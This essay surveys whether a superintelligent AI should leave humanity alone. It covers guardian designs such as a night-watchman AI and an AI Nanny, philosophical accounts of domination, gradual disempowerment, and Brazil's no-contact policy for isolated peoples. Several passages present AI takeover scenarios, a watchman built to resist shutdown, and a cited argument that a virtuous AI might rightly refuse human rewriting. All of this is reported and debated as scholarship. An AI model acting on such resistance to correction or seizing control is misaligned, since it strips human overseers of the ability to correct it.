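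With a standing offer, people could wait to see what happened to their neighbours, and they could change their minds. But the AI would have to stay, and the longer people relied on it, the more it could demand by threatening to leave. A standing offer might also lead researchers to give up, as few people would spend decades looking for a drug that anyone could get from the AI for free.

Helping only on request seems the least intrusive approach, because people take the first step. It would have protected the woman in the toy model from a planned series of gifts. But the AI would still have to decide whose requests to grant, and a general might ask for a weapon before anyone asked for a vaccine. Velleman's problem also remains, because once people know they only have to ask, dying without asking is a choice too. If they don't know, the person with malaria will never ask.

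Yudkowsky once wanted a kind superintelligence to give people plenty of choices and carry out their requests. He changed his mind because some options would let people ruin themselves in one moment of weakness. He would rather make people who want to edit their own brains learn the neuroscience first, in the hope that they would then know better. An AI could do this without taking anything from anyone, by not helping them until they had learned it. But he also suggests that a superintelligence might be justified in banning standard textbooks in some fields, so that people had to make the discoveries themselves. That would be interference, since it would stop people from teaching each other what they had learned.

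### Kind, respectful or indifferent?

An AI that could easily help people but never did might be indifferent to them, or it might value their independence so highly that it wouldn't risk disturbing it. Its behavior would usually be the same in either case.

Respectful, kind and indifferent AIs should behave differently when people face a danger they don't know about, like the person about to cross an unsafe bridge in Mill's example. If an asteroid were approaching and nobody had noticed, an AI that respected people would at least warn them, because a warning leaves the decision with them. A kind AI would probably also offer to deflect it. An indifferent AI would have no reason to do either.

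Velleman suggests another way to tell them apart, by distinguishing respect for people's autonomy from trying to increase their options. In his sense, you respect someone if you act only for reasons you could rationally share with them. An AI could do that and still give people nothing, but it would need a reason it could share with the people it refused. For example, it could tell a man who wanted his brain rewired that he might not endorse the result, but it is much harder to think of a reason it could give the parents of a child with malaria.

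These tests aren't conclusive. An indifferent AI that still needed people's cooperation could issue warnings and give thoughtful reasons to get it. A more reliable test is whether the AI keeps leaving people alone when it could gain a lot by interfering, but people might not survive if it failed. An AI could also sincerely value people and still let nature take its course, as Schwitzgebel's Daoist superintelligence would. But an AI that held back because it feared giving people power before they had the wisdom to use it would have little reason to refuse them a malaria vaccine. If it refused even that to people who asked for it, indifference would be the more likely explanation.

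## Would humans left alone also need a guardian?

An AI that leaves people alone, out of respect or indifference, controls only its own actions. If it left Earth and changed nothing there, the people who built it could build another superintelligence, and the new one might not be restrained. If each new superintelligence had a 90% chance of leaving people alone, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row would do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

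A superintelligence that had left for another star also wouldn't be there to stop people from harming one another. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen argues that the basic danger is that superintelligence confers power and makes dangerous technologies easier to obtain, whether or not an AI ever escapes control. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asks what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists could do if they joined terrorists who wanted to bring down civilisation.

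### Designs for a guardian

Eric Neyman, who works on aligning AI, proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a guardian in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). He imagines that researchers know how to align AI, but the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence and might go to war over it. The two countries could instead agree to build one superintelligence solely to keep the peace. This night watchman would stop invasions, genocides and large bioterror attacks, but leave ordinary murders to the police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the night watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone.

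The major powers would first write down the watchman's duties, then open the training process to each other so that nobody could build in a back door. The watchman would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure agreed in advance, which Neyman thinks should require a consensus of the major powers. He sees the watchman as temporary, giving people time to decide, with much better advice, whether they wanted a world government or something else.

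Commenters on the proposal found keeping the peace hard to define. One asks what the watchman would do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to make arrests, or if an ethnic group tried to secede from a state that was killing its members. Neyman accepts that China might sign only if the agreement made an exception for Taiwan, though he would regret the exception. Another commenter points out that countries can now go to war as a last resort when negotiations fail. If the watchman banned war, a great deal would depend on what replaced it as the last resort. On Earth each country could keep what it already has, but that rule wouldn't settle who gets the asteroids and stars that nobody owns.

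Davidad had a similar idea in 2022, and *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* collects his statements about it. His watchman would guarantee a basic level of security to its citizens, who might include AIs, and do nothing else. He thought everyone could have their own AI only if the watchman was there to stop those AIs from going to war. But a single serious failure in the watchman could be the end for everyone.

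He also suggested what the watchman should maximise. Let bᵢ be zero if nobody violates person i's boundaries and negative if somebody does. Let rᵢ be zero if that person has basic access to natural resources and negative if they fall short. The watchman's score is then

min over all people i of min(bᵢ, rᵢ),

so only the worst single number counts. This prevents the watchman from sacrificing one person to spare a million others a slightly smaller harm. But if someone whom it can't help is at −10, it gains nothing by raising a million others from −9 to 0. The resource term also makes it more than a guard, since a drought could lower the score even though nobody had attacked anyone. And davidad wanted it to defend aggressors' boundaries too, so it would presumably have to stop the bullet without shooting the gunman.

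Goertzel's "AI Nanny" would do much more. It would be about as much smarter than humans as humans are than apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its work, but it would also try to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of food and housing. After 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, which people would have had time to learn to build safely. Goertzel imagines a critic asking what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it, and replies only "Oops." He finds the idea of an AI Nanny odious, but he thinks government is odious too and still necessary.

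He begins his case for building it by claiming that nobody can halt technology and that small groups can do more and more damage with fewer resources. He adds that a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that reliably brought about a good long-term future. *Nanny AI* reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagree, because they think a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. A commenter makes a similar objection to Neyman's watchman, that anyone able to build it could perhaps build an AI that helped people flourish instead. One advantage of the narrower job is that China and the United States might agree on it without agreeing about how people should live.

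The physicist Max Tegmark describes two more guardians in *Life 3.0*, which Conn (2017) summarises in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. His "gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence. People have helper robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, but technological progress is "forever stymied". His "protector god" tries to make people as happy as possible while letting them feel in control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. Yudkowsky would probably object to the protector god, because he wants to steer his own life and not just believe he is steering it.

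The gatekeeper comes closest to an AI that simply leaves people alone. But it wouldn't stop a war or a pandemic unless one threatened to produce a rival AI.

### How Nozick's minimal state arises

Neyman takes the term "night watchman" from political theory, where Nozick made it popular. A night-watchman state, or minimal state, only protects people's lives, liberty, property and contracts. Anarchists objected even to this, because they held that any state violates rights by making people accept its monopoly on force. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick responds by trying to show how a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights.

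He starts with people who have rights but no government. They pay private agencies to protect them. The agencies agree on ways to settle disputes, because fighting each other is expensive. Customers prefer a large agency, since it can easily settle quarrels among its own clients, and eventually one agency dominates the territory.

Some people still refuse to join the dominant association. They punish wrongdoers themselves, perhaps by unreliable methods that could hurt the innocent, and the association forbids them to use those methods on its clients. But some of them would never have hurt an innocent person, so Nozick thinks the association must compensate them for the disadvantages of the ban. It is usually least expensive to protect them against its own clients, at a reduced price if they can't afford the full one. The association then has a near-monopoly on force and protects everyone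 in the territory, so it is in effect a state, although nobody set out to create one.

If a society forbids an epileptic to drive, the people who benefit from the ban owe him compensation only for the extra cost of getting around without driving. If taxis cost him $5,000 a year and a car would have cost $4,000, they owe him $1,000 a year.

None of the proposed AI guardians would arise this way. Neyman's would come from a treaty, and Goertzel allows that a single party might install his without asking anyone. An unaligned AI would probably just take over. That seems to matter for Nozick, because he justifies a state by how it arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this with the case of plunderers who seize power, become sincere libertarians and then use their power only to protect people's rights. Their state's legitimacy seems to depend mainly on how it behaves now. An AI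 that took over by force and then kept the peace could make the same argument, although people would have to hope that it continued to keep the peace.

### The exception for rival AIs

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that even an AI with no interest in guarding people has a reason to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. An AI strongly committed to non-interference could let people build the rival anyway, but the rival might then replace it and not share that commitment. So non-interference probably needs at least one exception if it is to last.

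The exception raises the problem Nozick had with risky activities. Reason's *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, a review of his book, gives the example of a machine that its owner runs on his land. It probably won't blow up, but if it did, it could destroy the whole neighbourhood. Nozick would let the neighbours forbid it if they compensated the owner for the disadvantages of the ban. A new superintelligence poses a similar risk to far more people.

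If an AI followed Nozick's rule, it would owe people compensation for the ban. They would have lost their best defense against other AIs, so it might have to defend them. Nozick's association owes outsiders protection for much the same reason, but only against its own clients, whom the outsiders may no longer punish themselves. By analogy, the AI would have to protect people from other AIs but not from burglars. People would also have lost the tool most likely to cure their diseases, and the easiest way to compensate them might be to provide the cures. A minimal exception to non-interference could then require the AI both to protect people and to provide for them.

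The AI could avoid owing compensation in two ways. First, Nozick requires no compensation for stopping reckless people, so the AI would owe nothing if a new superintelligence were very likely to kill everyone. But the AI would be judging that risk itself, and it would have a reason to ban even a rival that would greatly benefit humans and endanger only the AI. Second, it could reject Nozick's rule altogether, as an unaligned AI presumably would unless it happened to care about people's rights.

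### What a ban would require

To enforce the ban, an AI would have to know who was trying to build a rival. Training the strongest systems now takes large data centres, which are hard to hide. But if researchers found ways to halve the necessary computing power every year, a project that needs a million chips today would need only about one chip 20 years from now. The AI would then have to watch home computers as well, or stop the research that made such small projects possible.

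Voluntary lab inspections wouldn't be enough. One of Neyman's readers mentions that biology labs might inspect each other to show that no student was making anything terrible. Another replies that this helps little if the dangerous thing is cheap and easy to make, because the person making it won't volunteer to be inspected.

A third reader suggests inspectors who enforce a single ban and pass on nothing about any other subject, which could let them search much more widely than the police. Human inspectors can't forget what they have seen, but somebody could erase an AI inspector's memory after each search and keep only its official report. This would protect people's privacy from each other, though they would still have to trust whoever did the erasing. A commenter also warns that once wide searches exist, people will be tempted to use them for other purposes.

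The AI might have to supervise neuroscience as well as computer science, because someone could scan a brain, run it as software and speed it up, or enhance a living brain until its owner became a rival. Neyman offers a partial solution to the stagnation in Tegmark's gatekeeper scenario. His watchman could audit new AIs instead of banning them, and keep improving itself so that it could safely allow increasingly strong ones. But this works only if the watchman wants people to progress. An AI that cared only about its own safety would have little reason to audit projects it could forbid.

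Space travel is a problem too, because a ship could carry people out of the AI's sight. If they began building a rival one light-year away, the AI wouldn't see it for a year. It might ban such journeys or put guards on board instead. Soares thinks it unlikely that an AI would confine humanity to the solar system and keep its technology primitive forever. Shulman replied that an AI could avoid both restrictions while giving up little.

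Neyman wants limits on claiming space for another reason. Suppose England had signed a treaty in 1700 that traded its claims in Canada to other powers for the rest of the Milky Way. Nobody would think the treaty binding now, because its signers didn't know what they were giving away and couldn't speak for later generations. So if Singapore bought a large part of the universe today and sent probes to claim it, Neyman's watchman would stop the probes. One reader thinks this is unnecessary, because most of the world ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered lands between them. But a claim would be harder to ignore if the country's probes had already arrived.

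People under such a ban could still marry, vote, farm, start companies and do most kinds of science. They would lose some privacy and the chance to build anything that could challenge the AI. If the AI also kept everyone on Earth as a precaution, that would resemble preventive detention, locking people up for what they might do. Nozick, who had in mind a few dangerous people rather than a whole species, thinks this is rarely, if ever, justified. He says the public must compensate the people it detains, which might require detention centres as pleasant as resorts.

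### Is guarding still cheap?

If an AI stops people from building a rival only to protect itself, it isn't fulfilling any duty to them. If it protects them from somebody else, it is fulfilling a positive duty, Shue's duty to protect. But if the AI took away people's means of defending themselves, its duty to guard them would come from that earlier interference, because leaving them exposed would be more like removing the net from under a jumper than failing to put one up.

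Watching humans would probably take little energy, and Shulman thinks his superintelligent police could also run people's habitats and local infrastructure. If the police used as much power as all human bodies combined, 0.8 TW, that would be about a 200,000th of the sunlight the Earth receives. An AI that could leave people their daylight could therefore easily spare the power to police them.

The AI could expect to lose more resources to the remaining risk than it uses on the police. Suppose the chance of serious trouble from humans were one in a billion, which Christiano thinks an AI could easily improve on, and serious trouble meant losing everything. The expected loss would be a billionth of the AI's resources, a thousand times what a pico-pseudokind AI would give up. Such an AI would spare people only if it could push the risk below one in a trillion, which might mean watching them very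 closely. An AI that cared even less about humans would have to lower the risk further, and so leave them less freedom.

Guarding people against another superintelligence could take far more resources. The amount would depend on the attacker's strength, and against an equal the AI might have to use everything it had. It would often fight anyway to protect itself, which would benefit people even if it didn't care about them. But the two AIs might prefer a deal to a war, and a guardian that wanted only to protect itself could accept a deal that gave its rival the Earth.

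## Is being left alone by a more powerful AI a kind of freedom?

A guardian that could trade the Earth away would protect people only as long as it chose to. An AI that left them alone could also change its mind. Philosophers disagree about whether people whose safety depended on such a choice would be free.

In 1958 Isaiah Berlin described negative liberty as the area in which people can act without interference from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains it as how many doors are open to someone, whether or not they want to go through them. If their wants mattered, slaves could free themselves by learning to want less. Berlin contrasted negative liberty with positive liberty, which means being in control of one's own life. He distrusted the use of positive liberty in politics because rulers who claim to know what people's "real"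 selves want can bully them in the name of freeing them. An AI with firm ideas about how people should live could do the same, so negative liberty seems the safer thing to ask of it.

If an AI left people alone, they would be about as free by Berlin's standard as they are now, apart from any ban on building a rival AI.

### The kindly master

Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner think freedom requires both that no one interferes with you and that no one has the power to interfere at will. Pettit calls this second condition non-domination. On their view, a slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) adds the case of someone who showers a bad-tempered partner with praise to avoid an outburst, so that the partner may never have to interfere.

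Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to ancient Rome, where a slave was unfree however much latitude the master allowed. He defines interference broadly. It includes removing one of a person's options, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving the person about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. One can set out his argument like this:

1. People are free in a choice only if they can make it as they wish, whatever anyone else wants them to do.
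2. If another agent can interfere at will, they can choose as they wish only with that agent's permission.
3. This remains true even if the agent always gives permission.
4. So people under such a power aren't free in that choice, however kind the agent is.

A superintelligence that could destroy humanity at any time would have power over almost every choice people make. If it spared them, they would still be living only with its permission.

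In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies Pettit's theory to an AI that likes people. He starts from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if we're lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. In Pettit's "eyeball test", free people can look each other in the eye without any good reason for fear or deference. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence and to pander to it, much as dogs work to please whoever feeds them. He concludes that if there is a real risk of creating a superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

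People would have less reason to pander to an AI that ignored them, since it wouldn't be feeding them, but they would still have reason to avoid its attention. Anyone planning a faster computer or a ship to another star would have to wonder how the AI would react, and some would probably drop the plan without ever finding out.

### Does unused power matter?

Matthew Kramer's reply to Pettit uses a very similar case. He imagines a giant who is much stronger and cleverer than his neighbours and could easily rule them, but who hates the idea and goes off to live alone in a cave. Kramer thinks that if there is practically no chance of the giant coming back to rule them, his existence doesn't make his neighbours any less free. Pettit's argument seems to imply that the giant still dominates them.

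In *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, Carter (2007) argues that unused power reduces people's freedom only to the extent that someone might use it. On his view, you are unfree to do something if somebody would make it impossible were you to try. Nobody knows for certain what others would do, so freedom is a matter of probability. He thinks it would be very odd to call two people equally free if one faces a 99% chance of being prevented and the other a 1% chance.

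Suppose an AI that now leaves humanity alone has a one-in-a-million chance each year of turning on it. Over an 80-year life, the risk is about 0.008%, which hardly reduces anyone's freedom. If the yearly chance is 1%, the lifetime risk is about 55%. People would then be much less free on Carter's view too, even if the AI never interfered with them.

Carter also counts combinations of actions. When a bandit says "Your money or your life", the victim can keep the money or stay alive, but can't do both. An AI that would kill anybody who built a rival also removes a combination. People could build the rival or go on living, but not both, and they would be less free even if nobody ever tried.

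Carter and Kramer can agree that slaves are usually unfree, because most masters are fairly likely to interfere. But as Goldwater notes, they concede that this depends on likelihood and could have been otherwise. Pettit thinks that living under someone's power is a ground for complaint in itself, however likely interference is. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008), Carter considers whether the two definitions describe the same thing or two things that usually occur together.

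They differ in the case of the giant, whose neighbours don't seem to have lost much. But Kramer can stipulate that the giant will stay in his cave. People living near a superintelligence would have to estimate the chance that it would come back, and they might have very little evidence. If they couldn't tell whether the yearly risk was one in a million or one in a hundred, they couldn't tell how free they were in Carter's sense.

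### Is domination the real complaint?

Niko Kolodny doubts that non-domination is a single ideal. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he calls worries about domination an "unstable amalgam" of two other worries, one about being invaded and one about being someone's social inferior. The slave of a kindly master has reason for both, so the example can't show that there is a third worry.

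He also argues that if the possibility of interference were enough for domination, domination would be everywhere, because your neighbours could always band together and attack you. Pettit answers that a possible gang isn't an agent. You are dominated only if an actual agent has the power to interfere and knows it. Domination by a superintelligence is therefore only a possibility until one exists and knows what it can do, at which point people are actually dominated.

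Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can be each other's superiors or inferiors. On this view, an AI could be dangerous to people without ranking above them, and Sparrow's complaint about becoming pets would be largely mistaken. People would still lack protection from invasion, so the question would again be how likely the AI is to invade. But an AI could still create a hierarchy among humans. If it answered messages from only one family, that family would have power that everyone else lacked.

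One might also doubt that software can dominate anyone. Hamilton reports that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram think government by algorithm could reduce domination, partly because algorithms have no will of their own. A program that calculates pensions may indeed have no will. But Pettit counts a system as an agent if it reliably pursues a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its picture of the world. A superintelligence would easily meet that definition, whether or not it was conscious.

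### What could check a superintelligence?

Pettit doesn't think people need equal power to be free. Laws, social norms and the fear of being shunned can restrain a rich man. For people to be free alongside a superintelligence, something would have to restrain it too.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers whether human institutions could keep a superintelligence in check. He imagines one with limited legal authority that sincerely tries to do its job, and tests the arrangement against six requirements, including accountability and non-domination. It fails four of them for structural reasons. Legislators can keep a central bank in check even if it explains itself badly, because they can separately question its leaders, judge its results and replace them. With a superintelligence, each of these checks would depend on people's ability to judge what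 it was doing, so they would tend to fail together. Three checks that each have a 10% chance of failing will all fail one time in 1,000 if they are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together.

Some powerful people do give up power. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis. He resolved it in sixteen days and resigned. Rost points out that Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. A superintelligence might not live among anyone who expected that of it or could punish it.

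An AI's need for human labour could restrain it for a while. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* argues that people could discourage an AI from stealing what they produce, such as zinc, by refusing to produce it. Even an AI that enslaved people would have a reason to feed, treat and educate them if that increased their output. But it would still be their master, and it would lose this reason to look after them once machines could mine the zinc more cheaply.

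Other AIs might be a stronger check, and Rost leaves that possibility open. If two superintelligences would each stop the other from harming humans, neither could harm them at will. But people would then depend on the two never reaching an agreement. Pettit describes a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the others would support him if he taunted a newcomer. Together they dominate the newcomer, even if none of them says anything. AIs that knew they could count on each other would dominate people in the same way.

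An AI could also promise to leave people alone, but the promise works as a check only if somebody can penalize the AI for breaking it. The AI could give people that ability, for instance by letting them control part of its electricity supply. Pettit calls this kind of reciprocal power "antipower". But a superintelligence might later build another supply, or talk people out of cutting it off.

### Would dependable kindness be enough?

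Sparrow thinks that even if an AI's values guaranteed that it would never want to harm people, people would remain subject to its will as long as it could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, they would be free only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want this. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something so limited would really be an agent.

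Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) rejects this last doubt. Most people couldn't bring themselves to want to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. Luck's main objection is that Sparrow's argument would also apply to a perfectly good God, who could interfere with people whenever he chose and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should therefore hope that God doesn't exist.

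Luck prefers to question whether people should want complete freedom. If humanity became decadent and decided to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comfort, a future in which an AI could stop the attack would be better than one in which it couldn't. Parents also dominate their children, and the children would be worse off if their parents lacked that power. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while somebody is still able to stop them for the right reasons.

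This is a good argument that domination can be worth accepting, but it doesn't show that dominated people are free. It also doesn't support leaving humans alone, since an AI that did so would let them attack the aliens.

If people only want to stay alive, an AI that reliably leaves them alone may be all they need. But a check on the AI's power would also let them object to its decisions and get them changed. Suppose an AI is firmly committed to leaving people alone, but doesn't think that scanning their brains while they sleep counts as interference. Its firmness makes this mistake harder to correct. If people could still correct it, their check on the AI would be that ability, not the AI's good character.

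Good character might even make an AI harder to correct. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues from an Aristotelian view of ethics, on which highly intelligent agents flourish only if they can choose their own projects and resist arbitrary interference. A virtuous AI might therefore reasonably refuse to let humans rewrite it. Its makers could train it to be subordinate instead, but on this view that would make the AI's life worse. Humans who shared the world with very capable, virtuous AIs would no longer fully control whether humanity continued to flourish.

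### A tiny and final share

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov argues that if AI development continues on its present course, humanity will probably survive but never again be in charge. People might live extremely well, but with only a tiny share of the universe's resources and no prospect of getting more. His rough odds are 20% for extinction, 2% for humanity getting a significant share, and 1% for a future warped against people's wishes. That leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment.

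Like Christiano, he thinks training may give AIs at least a slight regard for humans. He compares this to how most people wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if they could save it easily and at no risk. One commenter thinks this outcome is fragile, because AIs that valued people slightly less would let them die out, while AIs that valued them slightly more would give them some real power.

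A tiny share could still be enormous, since even one galaxy might contain 100 billion stars. But Nesov points out that with so little matter to compute with, no descendant of humanity could ever grow to match the strongest AIs. A smaller share would also mean shorter lives or a smaller civilisation in the very distant future, when resources run low everywhere. He thinks people could get far more by waiting, even for 1,000 years, before building a superintelligence.

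Nesov doesn't think living under a superintelligence has to involve coercion. Human beings obey the laws of physics in every detail without being coerced by them. Unlike the laws of physics, though, a superintelligence could change its mind. He also suggests that AIs might make humanity harmless by denying it direct access to the physical world, for example if people lived as software on the AIs' computers. The AIs might never interfere with anything those people did, but they would still control their access to the world outside.

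Some people would be happy with an arrangement like this. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying in 2015 that we want to be "the family pet". A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog values freedom highly, but only as a means to other things, and thinks you should defer to something once it knows what you want better than you do. Many people would probably agree if their lives were good enough, since few expect a say in what happens to distant galaxies anyway.

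Their agreement would matter, but it wouldn't make them free in Pettit's sense, because a man who sells himself to a kind master is still under that master's power. They would also be agreeing on behalf of descendants who could never reverse the decision.

### Losing control without a takeover

People could lose control even if no AI seized it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that steady AI progress could wear away human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Governments now need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gives them a reason to keep people fairly content. If AIs did all of this, governments would have less reason to do so. Businesses would need fewer human workers, and AIs might produce most of what people read and watch. Making each AI do what its designers want wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the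 designers would be competing with each other.

No one has to violate a boundary at any stage. Replacing a company's accountants with software doesn't coerce anyone, and neither does asking an AI how to vote. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss as unintentional and not caused by any single agent or event. The scenario depends on AI continuing to improve, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds throughout the literature on gradual disempowerment.

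Commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett suggests that a peaceful and gradual loss of power could be good. The aristocracy lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and few people regret it. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, uses the same history as a warning. English aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth, and kings with absolute power became figureheads. The comparison may be too comforting for humans, because aristocrats lost power to other people, who needed the same food and air and lived under the same laws.

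It is hard to say who dominates whom in such a world. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke argues that a system of norms can disempower people even if nobody in particular dominates them. Kolodny replies that domination without a dominator makes little sense, and that the real complaint is about having less power than other people. But if every human lost power equally, nobody would end up with less than anyone else, so his complaint wouldn't apply either.

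Positive liberty seems to describe this loss better. Some philosophers, following Rousseau, call a whole society free when it governs itself. A society whose institutions no longer respond to its members would have lost that freedom, even if everyone in it could still do as they pleased at home.

People left alone by a more powerful AI might not be able to live freely for long. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz expects people to hand over more and more power voluntarily, and thinks they would be unlikely to survive the result for long. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes one way this could happen, in which AIs take over jobs until people can't afford to meet their basic needs. People would go hungry even if the AIs respected everyone's property throughout.

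## What have no-contact policies done for uncontacted peoples?

Some people already live beside a far more powerful society that has promised to leave them alone. At least 196 Indigenous groups in ten countries avoid contact with outsiders, according to Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025). Campaigners call them "uncontacted", but the groups know that outsiders exist, and most have metal tools that they found, traded for or took. Brazil has 124 of these groups, and since 1987 its government's policy has been not to seek them out.

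### From gifts to guard posts

For most of the twentieth century, Brazilian officials tried to "pacify" isolated peoples, often because somebody wanted to build a road or dam on their land. Contact specialists called sertanistas led "attraction fronts", which left gifts in the forest until people came out to meet them. Bina Matis, who lived through this in the 1970s, told Survival International that a plane first dropped machetes, axes and blankets near the village. Then officials came up the trail and hung knives and pans. People fell ill at the officials' camp and fled back into the forest, where many died of pneumonia. Over half the Matis died within a year of contact.

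The Panará had about 400 people before officials contacted them in 1973 to make way for a highway. 87 survived, according to Indigenous Peoples in Brazil's *Isolated groups*. The Waimiri Atroari fell from around 3,000 people to 500 after the builders of another highway forced contact on them.

In Peru, the oil company Shell flew over Nahua land, calling to the people through a megaphone. Contact came in 1984, after the Nahua looted a logging camp, and almost half of them died within six months. The journalist David Hill (2015), in *Scientists Must Let World's Most Isolated Tribes Make Own Decisions*, adds that some Nahua say they initiated contact, which would mean that choosing it didn't protect them.

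*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) collects records of 117 epidemics between 1875 and 2008, which killed over 11,000 people. In a typical case, 32 people out of 180 died within a year. Three quarters of the epidemics were measles, influenza or malaria. A disease like measles can't last long in a small, isolated population, because it infects nearly everybody and then runs out of people to infect. By the time it returns, the people who were immune may all have died of old age. Everyone then falls ill at once, and nobody is well enough to find food or look after the children.

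Sydney Possuelo, a sertanista at FUNAI, Brazil's agency for Indigenous affairs, thought good preparation could prevent such deaths. For the contact with the Arara people in 1981, he organised one of the best-equipped expeditions FUNAI had ever sent, with doctors, nurses, a helicopter and medicines, but Arara people still died. Six years later he organised a national meeting of sertanistas, who described their own work in the meeting's report as the spearhead of "a complex, cold and determined society". They decided that FUNAI should contact isolated peoples only when those peoples were in danger, and no longer to clear the way for construction. "Protection fronts" replaced the attraction fronts, and Possuelo ran the new department, with a few breaks, until 2006.

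Scientific American reports that he also persuaded the government on practical grounds, arguing that marking out land and guarding its borders made more sense than providing for contacted people indefinitely. So Brazil adopted restraint partly because it seemed to require fewer resources than helping, although guarding a border requires much more than doing nothing.

The 1988 constitution then recognised Indigenous peoples' right to the lands they traditionally occupy. As president of FUNAI in the 1990s, Possuelo helped mark out more than 100 territories, according to Mongabay's *Q&A with Sydney Possuelo, the most prominent specialist in isolated Indigenous peoples* (2023). According to *Indian Policy, Brazil*, FUNAI dismissed him in 2006 after he criticised a later president of the agency for saying that Indians had too much land.

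### How the policy works

FUNAI first has to prove, without making contact, that somebody lives in a place. Its teams look for footprints, abandoned shelters, gardens, hunting traps and pottery. The work is slow, and in 2022 FUNAI had confirmed only 28 of its 114 records of isolated groups, according to Brasil de Fato's *Força Nacional é chamada para atuar na proteção de indígenas isolados* (2022). Companies and ranchers who want the land have a reason to claim it is empty.

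Once FUNAI has evidence of isolated people, it can temporarily ban outsiders from the land. Land-grabbers often invade anyway, hoping that the ban will lapse and the government will legalise what they have taken. Permanent protection takes much longer. FUNAI confirmed in 1999 that isolated people lived in what is now the Kawahiva do Rio Pardo territory. The justice minister declared it Indigenous land in 2016, and surveyors finished marking its boundaries in 2026, according to FUNAI in Survival International's *Kawahiva land demarcation, 2026* (2026). The last step is a presidential decree, which had still not been issued in September 2026, according to the International Association for Religious Freedom's *Kawahiva land recognition* (2026).

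The Kawahiva territory covers 411,000 hectares. Survival International estimated in 2016 that fewer than three dozen Kawahiva were left, so there are more than 100 square kilometres for each person. People who live by hunting need a lot of forest, so leaving them alone takes far more land than feeding them would. The same would be true on a larger scale for an AI that left humans the whole Earth.

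A no-contact policy also requires people to keep outsiders away. FUNAI has 11 protection fronts with 29 bases, according to Brasil de Fato, and Indigenous neighbours do much of the remaining work. In the Arariboia territory in north-eastern Brazil, Guajajara volunteers patrol a forest they share with isolated Awá people, and intruders have killed some of the Guajajara for doing so.

The policy also needs a plan for when isolated people choose to make contact. In November 2026, about 20 Awá approached a government post in Arariboia. ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026) reports that they apparently asked for yams and took them back into the forest. The government sent health workers and started an emergency procedure, because even a short meeting can spread a fatal infection. It also warned against assuming that the Awá had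 given up their isolation. Nobody knows why they came, but Rao (2026), in *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food*, thinks it was probably because intruders have been destroying their forest.

### What became of the groups

No-contact policies make it hard to measure how isolated peoples are doing. In *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) used satellite images to track the gardens and villages of eight isolated groups over 10 to 14 years. They estimated populations by assuming about nine people per hectare of cleared land. One group on the Brazil-Peru border had cleared about 50 hectares, probably had around 400 people, and was clearly growing. The other seven had fewer than 120 people each and showed no sizable growth, and Walker and colleagues classed them all as critically endangered.

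This is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the seven groups are dying out. A village of 50 people growing by 1% a year would add about six people and two thirds of a hectare of garden in 12 years, which would be easy to miss among year-to-year changes. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that people who gave up gardening to hide from intruders would also seem to vanish. FUNAI's specialists, who watch these areas from the ground and the air, said in 2016 that isolated populations had grown in several parts of the Amazon.

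Survival International estimated in 2000 that there were at least 70 uncontacted peoples, and it now counts 196 peoples and groups. Most of that increase comes from better monitoring, and from loggers and miners driving people into view, so it doesn't show whether no-contact policies have helped.

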